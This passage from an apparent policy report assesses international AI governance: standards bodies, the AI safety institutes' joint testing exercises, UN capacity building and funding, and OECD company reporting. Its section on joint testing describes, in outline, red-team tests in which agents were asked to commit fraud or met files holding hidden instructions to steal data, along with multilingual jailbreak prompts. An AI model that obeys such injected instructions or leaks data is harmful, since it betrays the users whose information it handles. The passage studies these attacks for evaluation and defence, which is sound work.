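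All three routes depend on someone outside the standards body. A company that faces no law, customer demand or trade dispute over an AI standard can ignore it without consequence, and most do. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described adoption of international AI standards as low, with ISO/IEC 42001 among the exceptions.

### Why committees handle settled problems better

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write, use or compete with formal standards, concentrating on how to make large language models (systems that generate text) fair. They concluded that formal standards bodies should keep to "trailing-edge" issues, where practice has settled, and leave "leading-edge" ones to faster organizations.

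The most obvious reason is that an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. At the doubling rate that the UN scientific panel estimated for AI agents, the tasks they can complete would become 6 to 23 times as long in just 18 months. ISO and IEC have a faster procedure for adopting specifications that outside organizations have already written. It is still slow compared with AI development, and it involves less scrutiny, which makes it easier for a company to get its own preferences adopted.

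Consensus is also difficult because a language model writes text for thousands of purposes, so auditors have no single outcome to compare. With an older AI system that sorts job applicants, an auditor can compare how often it selects men and women. SC 42 agreed in October 2021 to ballot a proposal on treating bias in systems that classify or predict. The resulting specification, ISO/IEC TS 12791, came out in 2024. By then public attention had moved to language models, which the specification does not specifically address. National laws also conflict. One interviewee said that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to apply in Britain.

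Civil society groups, small companies and poorer countries lack the time and money to attend meetings, and one interviewee thought a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the procedures. Some large technology companies place experts in several national delegations and so influence several votes, but OpenAI and some other developers of advanced AI are largely absent. Bringing in more people also has a drawback, because newcomers reopen questions that the others had nearly settled.

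The absent developers have little commercial reason to take part. Internet companies needed common protocols to connect their networks, whereas a chatbot works without a safety standard. AI agents may partly change this, since they have to exchange messages with other agents and use other companies' tools. Two open specifications, Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol, already serve this purpose, and both were developed outside the formal bodies. But an agreed message format does not limit what an agent may do. In 2025 the ITU found no formal standard for communication between agents, for secure connections to tools, or for controls on autonomous systems that modify themselves.

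The ITU also repeated the advice to stay with settled problems, which is striking from a standards body. This is not independent confirmation, because the ITU's discussion of gaps draws mostly on Roberts and Ziosi. The ITU also turns one interviewee's remark about people who spend 80 hours a week on standards into a general statement about technology companies' staff. Fairness is an unusually hard case because it involves moral values and equality law, and Roberts and Ziosi warn against generalizing from it. Countries might agree sooner on how to report cybersecurity test results, but publishing the agreement would still take at least 18 months.

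Roberts and Ziosi propose that formal bodies write the general procedure, such as a requirement that developers test a model before release, while industry groups and AI safety institutes write and update the detailed tests. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) show one way to start in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, which compares developers' own safety frameworks with international risk-management standards to find where they agree and diverge. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues for involving the institutes, which have both technical staff and government backing. It considers three groups that could lead the work: the states that signed a declaration at the 2024 Seoul summit, those states together with China, or all countries.

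The links needed for such a division are still weak. ISO's list of organizations in formal liaison with SC 42 includes the OECD, UNESCO, the ITU and MLCommons, an industry group that writes AI benchmarks, but no AI safety institute. An institute can send experts through its national delegation, but it cannot directly propose a new test when an old one stops working.

### New work in 2026

SC 42 has nevertheless started work on testing generative AI. Singapore proposed a standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). SC 42 discussed it in Singapore in April 2026, at a meeting expected to draw more than 250 experts, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems*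 describes it as a technical specification at an early stage. If it follows the usual schedule, counted from that meeting, it will be published between October 2027 and April 2029.

The Singaporean agency calls this the first international standard of its kind. The ITU had already adopted F.748.44, a standard for benchmarking foundation models, in March 2025, and its backers also called it a world first. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that they are now building a testing system based on it, with a Chinese state-backed academy leading the work. The two projects may complement each other, since red teaming goes beyond benchmark scores, but they could also leave developers with two rival sets of tests.

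Work on agents is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the ITU launched one focus group on verifying the identity of AI agents and another on embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines. Focus groups do preparatory work for standards but do not adopt them. The identity group's backers include Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales, and the French and Korean governments. Knowing whose agent is making a request would help a bank or website decide whether to trust it, but would not prevent a properly identified agent from doing harm.

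ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Newsletter No.10 (Q2 2026)* (2026) reports groups on virtual worlds and brain-inspired computing, and a survey to find new subjects for standards, but no group on AI agents. Newsletters leave things out, so this is only weak evidence that no such work exists. ISO and IEC have also merged their procedural rules into a single edition, in force since 5 October 2026, which should reduce confusion but does not speed up agreement between countries.

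Agreement may be getting harder to reach. Philippe Metzger, the IEC's secretary-general, told Stokel-Walker in July that the world had become more fragmented and that "it's much more difficult to reach consensus." This is one official's impression, without figures on delayed or abandoned projects, but he runs an organization that depends on consensus and has little reason to exaggerate how hard it is to reach. If he is right, formal bodies will find it harder to speed up just as developers need newer standards.

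### Rating

| Test | OECD and UNESCO principles | Council of Europe convention | ISO/IEC and ITU standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Decisions of member states | Treaty text, not in force | Decisions of members, with AI as SC 42's whole remit |
| Reach | The United States belongs to the OECD and China does not; both belong to UNESCO until the US departure | The United States has signed but not ratified; China has not signed | Both countries take part, but some leading developers stay away |
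| Product | Texts of 2019 and 2021, with one revision in 2024 | One ratification, no Conference of the Parties yet | Dozens of standards, few of them on advanced AI |
| Leverage | Political pressure | Binding once in force, with wide choice over private companies | Only through laws, contracts and trade rules |

Existing bodies partly perform this function. They reach further than the scientific assessors because American and Chinese experts work in the same committees and vote on the same drafts. They also publish regularly, and regulators can often build on their standards for ordinary uses of AI. They still lack detailed, up-to-date standards for testing and controlling advanced AI, including agents, that the leading developers help write and have some reason to follow.

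## Testing advanced models jointly

Standards committees lack detailed tests for advanced AI partly because few of their members run such tests. The ten members of the network of AI safety institutes do run them, and have published three joint exercises. These were meant mainly to improve testing methods rather than to judge particular models.

### Ten members and a coordinator

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was founded in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 and built on a statement of intent from the AI summit in Seoul that May. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the member institutes as technical organisations that help governments and the public understand the risks of advanced AI. The institutes represent Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

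In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The announcement mentions no budget, secretariat or legal status, so the institutes presumably pay for joint work themselves.

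The new name drops the word "safety", which two members had already dropped from their own names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

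### The three exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, with Japan and the United Kingdom named as co-leaders at first | Singapore and the United Kingdom |
| Institutes | Three named leaders, other roles undocumented | Nine or ten, depending on the source | Nine, without the United States |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four unnamed models in the main tests, at least three of them open-weight |
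| Subject | General knowledge, invented answers, several languages | Safeguards in ten languages | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, plus hacking |

The first lesson the International Network of AI Safety Institutes drew from its pilot was that small differences in method can greatly affect the results. The two later exercises produced examples of this.

The second exercise tested whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Singapore's institute ran the models in all ten languages. Another language model judged the responses, and human annotators checked them. The annotators rated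 85% of one model's responses acceptable and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were slightly weaker in most other languages than in English.

The human and machine judges disagreed on 19% of the Japanese responses and 15% of the Telugu ones. Most often, the machine judge had missed that a model gave harmful information after opening with a warning. In one example, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model explained what the test required and recommended legal advice. The machine judge accepted this answer, but the human thought it encouraged the user.

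Some prompts also changed meaning between countries. Canada's annotators judged the Cantonese responses from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the model to violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A model that helped the user would have failed the test without infringing copyright there.

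The third exercise tested agents. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that Singapore led tests of fraud and data leaks, in which two models worked with simulated tools. In some tasks, the agent was asked to commit fraud. In others, the request was harmless, but a file contained a hidden instruction to steal data, or the agent could carelessly leak a password. The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. These rates are much lower than those in the second exercise, but the models and tasks were different.

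An agent can also pass because it is incompetent. Canada's testers found that hidden instructions were less likely to succeed in Farsi than in English. They attributed this to the agents' trouble with the translated tools and expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved. Nobody has explained some discrepancies between the teams' results. For example, the Canadian team reports that the larger model's pass rate in English is 57%, while the French team reports 60%.

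Britain led the hacking tests, which it ran with Australia and the EU's AI Office. Two open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, attempted 119 puzzles ten times each while the testers varied one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference. A higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's success rate and hardly affected the other's. (The detailed analysis and the summary disagree about which model was which, an awkward slip in a report on careful method.)

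Faulty puzzles and chance affected the results more than several of the settings did. One prompt gave the wrong name for a file, encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. In the easier of the two puzzle sets, each model solved about half of the puzzles on some attempts but not on others. A single attempt is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do, yet Singapore's results on fraud and data leaks come from one run for each model and language.

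In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded every member's role in the three exercises. The leading institutes ran the models and built the tools for scoring them. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks and Canada analysed results, but neither is recorded as running a model in any exercise. Canada is rich, so lack of money cannot fully explain this division of labour. In the third exercise, the machine judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's annotators could spot the errors in Kiswahili, but they had little control over the scoring system that produced them.

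Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes a smaller follow-up, run with a partner, that used more realistic tasks to study data leaks during routine work.

### Why thresholds need comparable results

An international agreement might one day require extra safeguards for any model that is good enough at hacking. Institutes in different countries would then have to agree on whether a given model had crossed the threshold. In the third exercise, one model's success rate on the easier set of puzzles was 67.5% with the standard prompt and 62% with a prompt that told it to reason in more detail. If the threshold were 65%, two laboratories using different prompts would have disagreed about whether the model crossed it. The statistical analysis found no significant effect from changing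 prompts, so the gap may be partly chance, but governments would still have to decide which score counted.

A developer would prefer the test settings that gave its model the lower score, while a rival government might prefer those that gave the higher one. Without an agreed method, neither could show that the other was wrong. Many testing mistakes make a model look less capable than it is. A missing file or a budget that runs out too early can only lower its score, so a careless institute is more likely to clear a dangerous hacking model than to stop a harmless one.

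Interest in comparable tests extends beyond the network. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report led from Beijing and Cambridge, puts coordinated safety evaluations first among its five proposals for international cooperation. It calls for evidence that others can compare and review.

Governments can set some thresholds without comparable tests. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations. Anyone with the training records can check that total, but compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Governments could also set a threshold for hacking ability with a wide margin of error and tighten it later. This would catch extreme cases but leave borderline ones unresolved, and those are the most likely to cause disputes.

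The network has started to write down a common method. It published its first points of agreement in February 2026, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Its first full guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July. The guidance, described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), advises outside evaluators on how to define a test's purpose, make scores comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs. The members plan to work on agents next.

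Two institutes could get identical scores for a model and both be wrong about how it will behave in use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may mean little outside the specific settings of the test. If the institutes used a common method, they could at least discover the error together by comparing the same score with what happened after release.

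### Who can test a model before release

The British and American institutes get early access to models mainly through voluntary agreements with developers. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after their release. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Because the arrangements are voluntary, a developer can limit what the testers see, give them little time or stop cooperating.

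The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has the legal power under the AI Act to demand access to a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. This power does not amount to routine testing of every model before release.

An institute with neither an agreement nor such a power can still download an open-weight model, run it on its own computers and study its internal activity. In the third exercise, France ran one of its tests on a model it hosted itself. An institute can also pay to use a closed model, whose parameters the developer keeps private, and send it prompts like any other customer.

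It cannot test a closed model before release, test it without the developer's safeguards, or examine its internal workings. Adan and colleagues note that tests on released models come too late to influence the release decision. They also cite earlier research showing that people who probe models risk losing access or receiving legal threats.

These limits help explain why the joint exercises have relied heavily on open-weight models and public test questions, which every institute can obtain without anyone sharing a developer's secrets. As a result, the exercises provide little direct evidence about the most capable closed models, which matter most for an international threshold. The third exercise included a closed model, but the institutes withheld its name.

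Some secrecy would still be necessary even if everyone had more access. FedScoop reports that the American centre worked with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, on 600 chemistry questions with both peaceful and harmful uses. They keep the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but a foreign institute cannot repeat the test unless the Americans share the questions. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding data that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. The network's members could exchange such material privately if they trust one another to protect it.

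Developers may soon work with more outside evaluators. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. A company could keep this pledge by hiring a private firm, so the pledge may not help the network's other members. NPR also reports that outside evaluators have little leverage over the companies they assess and face potential conflicts of interest.

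### What the members share in research

In 2023, Ho and colleagues listed no existing body for joint safety research. The network's members now share software, data and methods. Singapore put the prompts from the second exercise into Moonshot, its free testing toolkit. Britain contributed a statistical method to work out which settings affect an agent's score. The third exercise used American code to run some of the hacking puzzles, although the United States did not take part.

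All of this helps institutes measure the dangers of AI systems, but finding out how to reduce them takes different research. The Alignment Project, which the British institute launched in July 2025 with an initial £15 million, provides joint funding for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Its partners include Canada's institute, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, but it is a British programme rather than a project of the whole network.

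### Whether the network should become an inspectorate

The main argument for turning the network into an inspectorate is that its members already employ many of the few people who know how to test advanced AI. A new organization would have to compete for the same staff and develop methods that the network already has. Voluntary access also leaves the public dependent on developers' cooperation, which could end when a test produces unwelcome results.

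But the network could not give itself the power to inspect, because inspectors need a legal right of access that only governments can create, through national law or a treaty. Developers would probably also be more guarded if information shared with one institute could lead to a penalty in another country. The United States missed the third exercise even though it involved no inspections of companies. An American government that objected to a UN panel with no power over anyone would be unlikely to stay in a network that could inspect American developers.

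For now, the network is more useful as a technical group. It can still support enforcement, because the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, is already a member and can apply methods it developed with the others. Other governments could give their own regulators similar powers. Inspections would then remain national, while the institutes would agree on how to run the tests. This arrangement would not help with a developer in a country that refuses to regulate, but neither would an inspectorate without that country's consent.

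### Rating

| Test | Joint testing | Joint safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Mission statement of 2024, with no treaty | The same statement, plus national programmes |
| Reach | The United States is a member but missed the third exercise; China is not a member | Both the network and the British-led fund lack China |
| Product | Three exercises up to July 2025, then guidance in 2026 | Shared tools and methods, and grants through the British-led fund |
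| Leverage | Voluntary agreements in Britain and the United States, legal powers only in the EU | No common right to study closed models |

Existing bodies partly perform both joint testing and joint research. Joint testing only just counts as partly performed, because the network has published guidance but no new joint exercise since July 2025. The network still needs to test the most capable models regularly, including before release, and produce results that several institutes can reproduce. Joint research has made more progress on measuring dangerous behaviour than on preventing it, which the network as a whole has not yet worked on.

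## Helping countries apply the rules and gain access to AI

Most governments outside the network of AI safety institutes are far from able to test a model. In 2024, 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, according to the Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). A government without a strategy may have endorsed UNESCO's Recommendation but still lack the officials, laws and computers to act on it.

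International bodies can help such governments turn principles and standards into policy. They can also widen access to AI, which requires skills, compute and models. UN agencies already provide substantial advice and training, but very little compute.

### UNESCO's readiness assessment

UNESCO's main instrument for applying the Recommendation is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a long questionnaire about a country's ability to govern and use AI. Once a government agrees to take part, an independent expert or research organization gathers the answers, with support from UNESCO and a national team that includes officials, academics, companies and civil society. The questions cover law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. Some require statistics, such as the share of people with internet access, and others are about whether the country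 has a particular law or policy.

The resulting country report describes the gaps and recommends how the government should address them. UNESCO publishes the reports online but cannot force governments to act on them.

New countries are still joining. Kazakhstan started its assessment in May 2026 with UNESCO's Almaty office, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026). The number of countries that have finished is less clear. The ITU's 2025 figure of nearly 60 covers all countries working with UNESCO on the Recommendation, so it is at best an upper limit on how many had finished by then.

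Chile is the best-known example of policy changing after an assessment. It completed the assessment in 2023, and in 2024 its government updated the national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. UNESCO credits its recommendations for these changes. They may well have helped, but Chile had adopted an AI policy two years before the assessment, and the bill sorts AI systems by risk much as the EU's AI Act does. Governments that volunteer for an assessment are also probably already planning to act. A fairer test would compare them with similar countries that did not take part.

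### Advice and training

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) has its own AI Readiness Assessment, so a small ministry could have to answer similar questions for two UN agencies. The Secretary-General's report calls the agencies' programmes promising but says they need steadier funding and better coordination.

Training is the most common form of help. According to the ITU's online catalogue of UN activities, the ITU's standardization bureau pairs AI experts with practitioners in developing countries, UNESCO has trained judges and other court staff in more than 165 countries to use AI responsibly, and the UN's disarmament research institute runs a fellowship on AI for women diplomats. The number of countries reached is a poor measure of how much people learned, because it counts a single workshop the same as years of work with a national court system.

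### AI for Good and its commission

The ITU's best-known AI activity is AI for Good, an annual summit in Geneva that began in 2017. The ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) reports that the 2026 summit and a parallel forum on digital development drew over 12,000 participants from 177 countries. AI for Good also runs an online community and collects examples of AI use that other countries can copy.

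On 2 July 2026 the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, co-chair it, and the ITU provides the secretariat. The commission covers public trust in AI, access to infrastructure and skills, and the use of AI on global problems. Its members meet once a year at the summit and issue calls to action. They can urge a company to donate computing time, but the commission's published plans include no budget for buying it.

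The ITU modelled the commission on the Broadband Commission, which it set up with UNESCO in 2010 to promote internet access. Munga (2026), in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, credits the Broadband Commission with more than seventy policy recommendations and with helping to start a project that connects schools to the internet. But it missed its target of getting everyone online, and only 36% of people in Africa use the internet. That target is a harsh standard for an advisory body, which could not have connected a continent itself, but the shortfall suggests that advocacy achieves little where the main obstacle is money.

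The commission's membership drew criticism within days. InfoCom's *Η ITU εγκαινιάζει παγκόσμια επιτροπή για την υπεύθυνη ανάπτυξη της AI* (2026) lists the presidents of Estonia and Iceland, five ministers, several heads of international organizations, and executives from companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Chinese firm ZTE. Insurgente's *La Comisión para la IA de la ONU nace con amplia mayoría* (2026) reports that 27 of the 44 members come from companies and investment funds. Insurgente is a partisan outlet, but InfoCom's list makes a corporate majority plausible. Stokel-Walker notes that the American and Chinese governments have no seat.

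More than 45 organizations and experts objected in *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). They pointed out that the ITU had spent two decades defending the principle that governments, companies, academics and civil society should shape internet policy together. They asked for independent civil society and academic members, a regular channel for outside expertise, and an explanation of how the commission relates to the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. One signatory, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker that groups working with vulnerable people are the first to hear from people harmed by AI.

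There is a case for a commission full of executives, since their companies own most of the computing power that poorer countries want, but civil society groups could join without replacing them. At the launch, Bogdan-Martin said the task needed partners "from across sectors", according to ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good*.

The ITU does not appear to have answered the letter publicly, and the closest thing to a reply is a change to the AI for Good Global Commission's website. On 30 June, its *About the Commission* page listed civil society among the groups that the commission brings together. By 19 August, the commission had removed civil society from that list and promised that new commissioners would bring a wider range of perspectives. The edit made the description more accurate, and the promise may yet meet the critics'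 first request. On the critics' question about overlap, the page had said since June only that the commission would "complement" the panel and the Dialogue.

### A network of 27 centres

A separate network, led by member states and supported by the UN, links national centres that teach people about AI. The Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building started in Geneva on 5 July 2026, when 19 countries and organizations signed its framework, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). By November it had 27 centres in five regions, according to a speech by Guterres reported by the Emirati news agency WAM (2026).

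Accounts of who started the network differ. The Shanghai government says that a centre at Fudan University helped coordinate the launch, while the Saudi newspaper Okaz says the network came out of cooperation between Saudi institutions and Kenya. Both accounts could be true, and several governments evidently think the network is worth taking credit for. China's interest fits its broader effort to lead on AI cooperation, which includes hosting the World AI Cooperation Organization.

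The network plans to run training programmes, exchange knowledge and promote open computing infrastructure, though promoting infrastructure does not commit anyone to building it. Its centres already have the staff to start on training and knowledge exchange. Fudan's centre, for instance, had been training officials and researchers from developing countries for a year before the launch.

### Why compute is harder to share

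The UN system has many training courses and hardly any shared computers. This is probably largely because a course gets cheaper per person as more people take it, while a chip that one country is using is unavailable to others and needs electricity, cooling and eventually replacement.

The Secretary-General's report sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have weak connectivity, unstable power and few trained people, and tier 4 countries train large models. In tiers 0 and 1, investors don't fund infrastructure because they see too little return. The report recommends that these countries start with a small amount of local compute and rent the rest through cloud services, with money from taxes, philanthropy or aid. Renting is quicker than building a data centre, but it leaves the country dependent on a foreign company's prices and terms.

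Several groups have proposed sharing compute between countries. In January 2026, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) outlined a framework that would link regional hubs, shared compute and multilingual data, with a voluntary trust fund or a system of credits. In November, participants at the Bridgetown summit on AI safety proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A pool would suit small countries that could not make full use of expensive chips alone. Members would still have to agree on who hosts the machines, who pays for the power and whose work runs first.

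The most concrete recent step is a partnership between UNDP and the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* (Whitehead, 2026) describes better access to compute in Africa as the partnership's stated priority. This is still an aim, so it does not yet give African researchers the compute to run models.

European countries have shown that sharing computing power can work. Through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU and most European countries buy supercomputers together and give researchers and companies time on them. But its members are mostly rich, and before buying the first machine they already had a common budget and legal system, which the poorest countries lack.

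Access to models is less of a problem, because countries can adapt open-weight ones, though they still need computers to run them. The Secretary-General's report recommends adapting these models over building one from scratch, which costs far more. But developers can stop publishing open-weight models, and none of the UN programmes gives a country a right to use a closed one.

### A fund without donors

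A proposed UN Global Fund for AI would address the shortage of money. The High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended the fund in 2024, and the General Assembly then asked Secretary-General António Guterres for voluntary ways to finance this kind of help. His report of July 2025 suggested an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, enough to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. A country at tier 1 has basic skills, compute, data and models, plus a national strategy. In a February 2026 speech on the UN website, Guterres set the target at $3 billion, which he called less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue.

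Nobody appears to have pledged any money to the fund. The German newspaper Berliner Zeitung reported in November that the Bridgetown summit's closing declaration contains no firm commitments and names no donors. The UN's progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*, shows one completed milestone, the submission of the Secretary-General's report. Guterres, the fund's most prominent advocate, leaves office in December.

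Other announcements do not close the gap. The report mentions a $60 billion fund that an African summit resolved to create in 2025, but says that several recent announcements do not identify a source of money. Even if that fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still receive nothing.

The report's more inventive ideas for raising money look weaker on inspection. One is for large technology platforms to donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion in transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower. The report cites as an encouraging precedent a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. But that charge was compulsory for passengers and still took almost two decades to raise less than the AI fund's initial target, whereas platforms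 could stop donating at any time.

Another idea is to sell bonds, as governments did to pay for vaccines. Donors made legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank raised money from investors against those pledges. This nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in its first five years. But bonds only bring forward money that donors have already promised, so the AI fund would need pledges before it could borrow. Debt relief avoids the need for pledges. A creditor cancels part of a poor country's debt if the country spends the same amount on AI. That would leave less of the savings for clinics or roads, which the country's government may reasonably think more urgent.

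### Joint development of advanced AI

No international body is known to develop advanced AI. The UN's computing centre, UNICC, comes closest. *A New Artificial Intelligence Hub to Accelerate AI Deployment* (UNICC, 2025) describes a hub that deploys AI for UN organizations and seeks partnerships with technology companies, universities and foundations, but this work is very different from training a frontier model. The proposed fund would not fill this gap either, because it aims to lift countries out of tier 0, while training large models belongs to tier 4 and often depends on private investors.

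### Rating

| Test | Helping governments apply the rules | Widening access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | UNESCO's Recommendation and the remits of several UN agencies | General Assembly request for financing options, plus agencies' own programmes |
| Reach | China belongs to UNESCO and the United States is leaving | China takes part in the network of centres; neither government sits on the ITU's commission |
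| Product | Readiness reports, policy advice and training | Regular training, but no global supply of compute or models |
| Leverage | Governments volunteer and can ignore the advice | Depends on donors and companies |

Existing bodies partly perform both functions, helping countries apply the rules and widening access to AI. They have no way to reach governments that do not ask for help with the rules, and there is no good evidence that their advice changes policy. Widening access is rated as partly performed only because of training. Shared compute and guaranteed access to models would count as not performed if they were rated separately. The joint development of advanced AI also counts as not performed.

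## Collecting company reports and incident records

A government that has adopted rules for AI still needs to know what developers are doing and what has gone wrong. The OECD publishes reports that companies write about their own safety practices, and it runs a database of AI incidents taken from the news. No other international body comes as close to overseeing AI companies, but the OECD does not check whether the company reports or news stories are true.

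### What a company is asked

The company reports come from the G7's Hiroshima Process, whose code of conduct lists 11 actions for developers to take, such as assessing risks before release and marking AI-generated content. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how companies apply the code. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the result was a standard set of questions, launched in February 2025.

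*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that the framework's first version had 39 questions under seven headings. Each company described how it tested for risks, secured its systems, handled incidents and told users that content was AI-made, along with its governance, its safety research and its work for the wider public good. The framework set no page limit, and each company chose whether to write about one model or the whole business.

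The OECD launched a second version of its questionnaire on 28 May 2026. The new version tailors questions to model developers, application developers and organizations that only use AI, and adds questions on AI agents (OECD, 2026). Several questions combine tick-boxes with free text, so readers can at least count how many companies claim a given practice.

The OECD checks very little before publishing an organization's report. Under the rules in the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that the organization is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. The organization attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then publishes them in full, with a disclaimer that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them.

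The pilot rules allow the OECD to request unpublished supporting information and to delist an organization whose conduct doesn't match its report. But OECD staff don't assess the substance of the reports, so they would probably learn of a mismatch only if a journalist, a rival or a former employee told them.

### Who has answered

By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from more than 40 organizations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Meta, xAI and Chinese developers have not reported. Organizations are eligible if they are based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has signed up to the OECD's AI recommendation. China meets none of these conditions.

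Many of the others are far from frontier AI development, including a South Korean preparatory school, the Paris public transport operator and several very small consultancies. Ten of the 2026 reports came from France, which had produced none in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of the new version, so the increase is probably partly due to French officials asking French companies to take part.

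More than 50 organizations had promised to use the new version when it came out, but fewer than half of them had done so by the end of November. Mistral AI, France's best-known developer, was among those that had not. At least nine of the 25 organizations that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not reported again, although the pilot rules called for a report every 12 months. Some of them may still be writing their reports. The OECD originally wanted reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but its *Inside AI risk management* now gives 15 January 2027 as the cut-off.

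### What a reader learns from the reports

Bogen and colleagues, mostly from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, read the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of the framework's designers and users. They found most answers high-level and hard to verify. Companies said they had safety evaluations and red teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores that would show how well these work. Most also did not distinguish what they already do from what they are planning or piloting.

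Part of the problem was that many questions asked whether an organization does something, which invites companies to answer yes and add a paragraph about policy. The answers also differed in scope. Thirteen companies described the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one concentrated on a single model.

The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and their length had little to do with how powerful a company's models are. Bogen and colleagues list 10 pages from Anthropic, 30 from OpenAI and 43 from TELUS Digital, a Canadian firm that marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI. A short report can still direct readers to a lot of information, since some developers linked to long documents on their own websites. But a company can later edit or delete those pages, which makes it harder to see what has changed from year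 to year.

The second version should make comparison easier. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of 31 organizations build or deploy AI agents, and that 20 of those 26 report specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight describe looking beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach, where much of the danger lies. These counts would have been harder to make from the first set of reports. They still rely on what organizations claim, though, and a company that ticks a box for restricting its agents' permissions may restrict them in every product or in only one.

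### Incidents, hazards and the news

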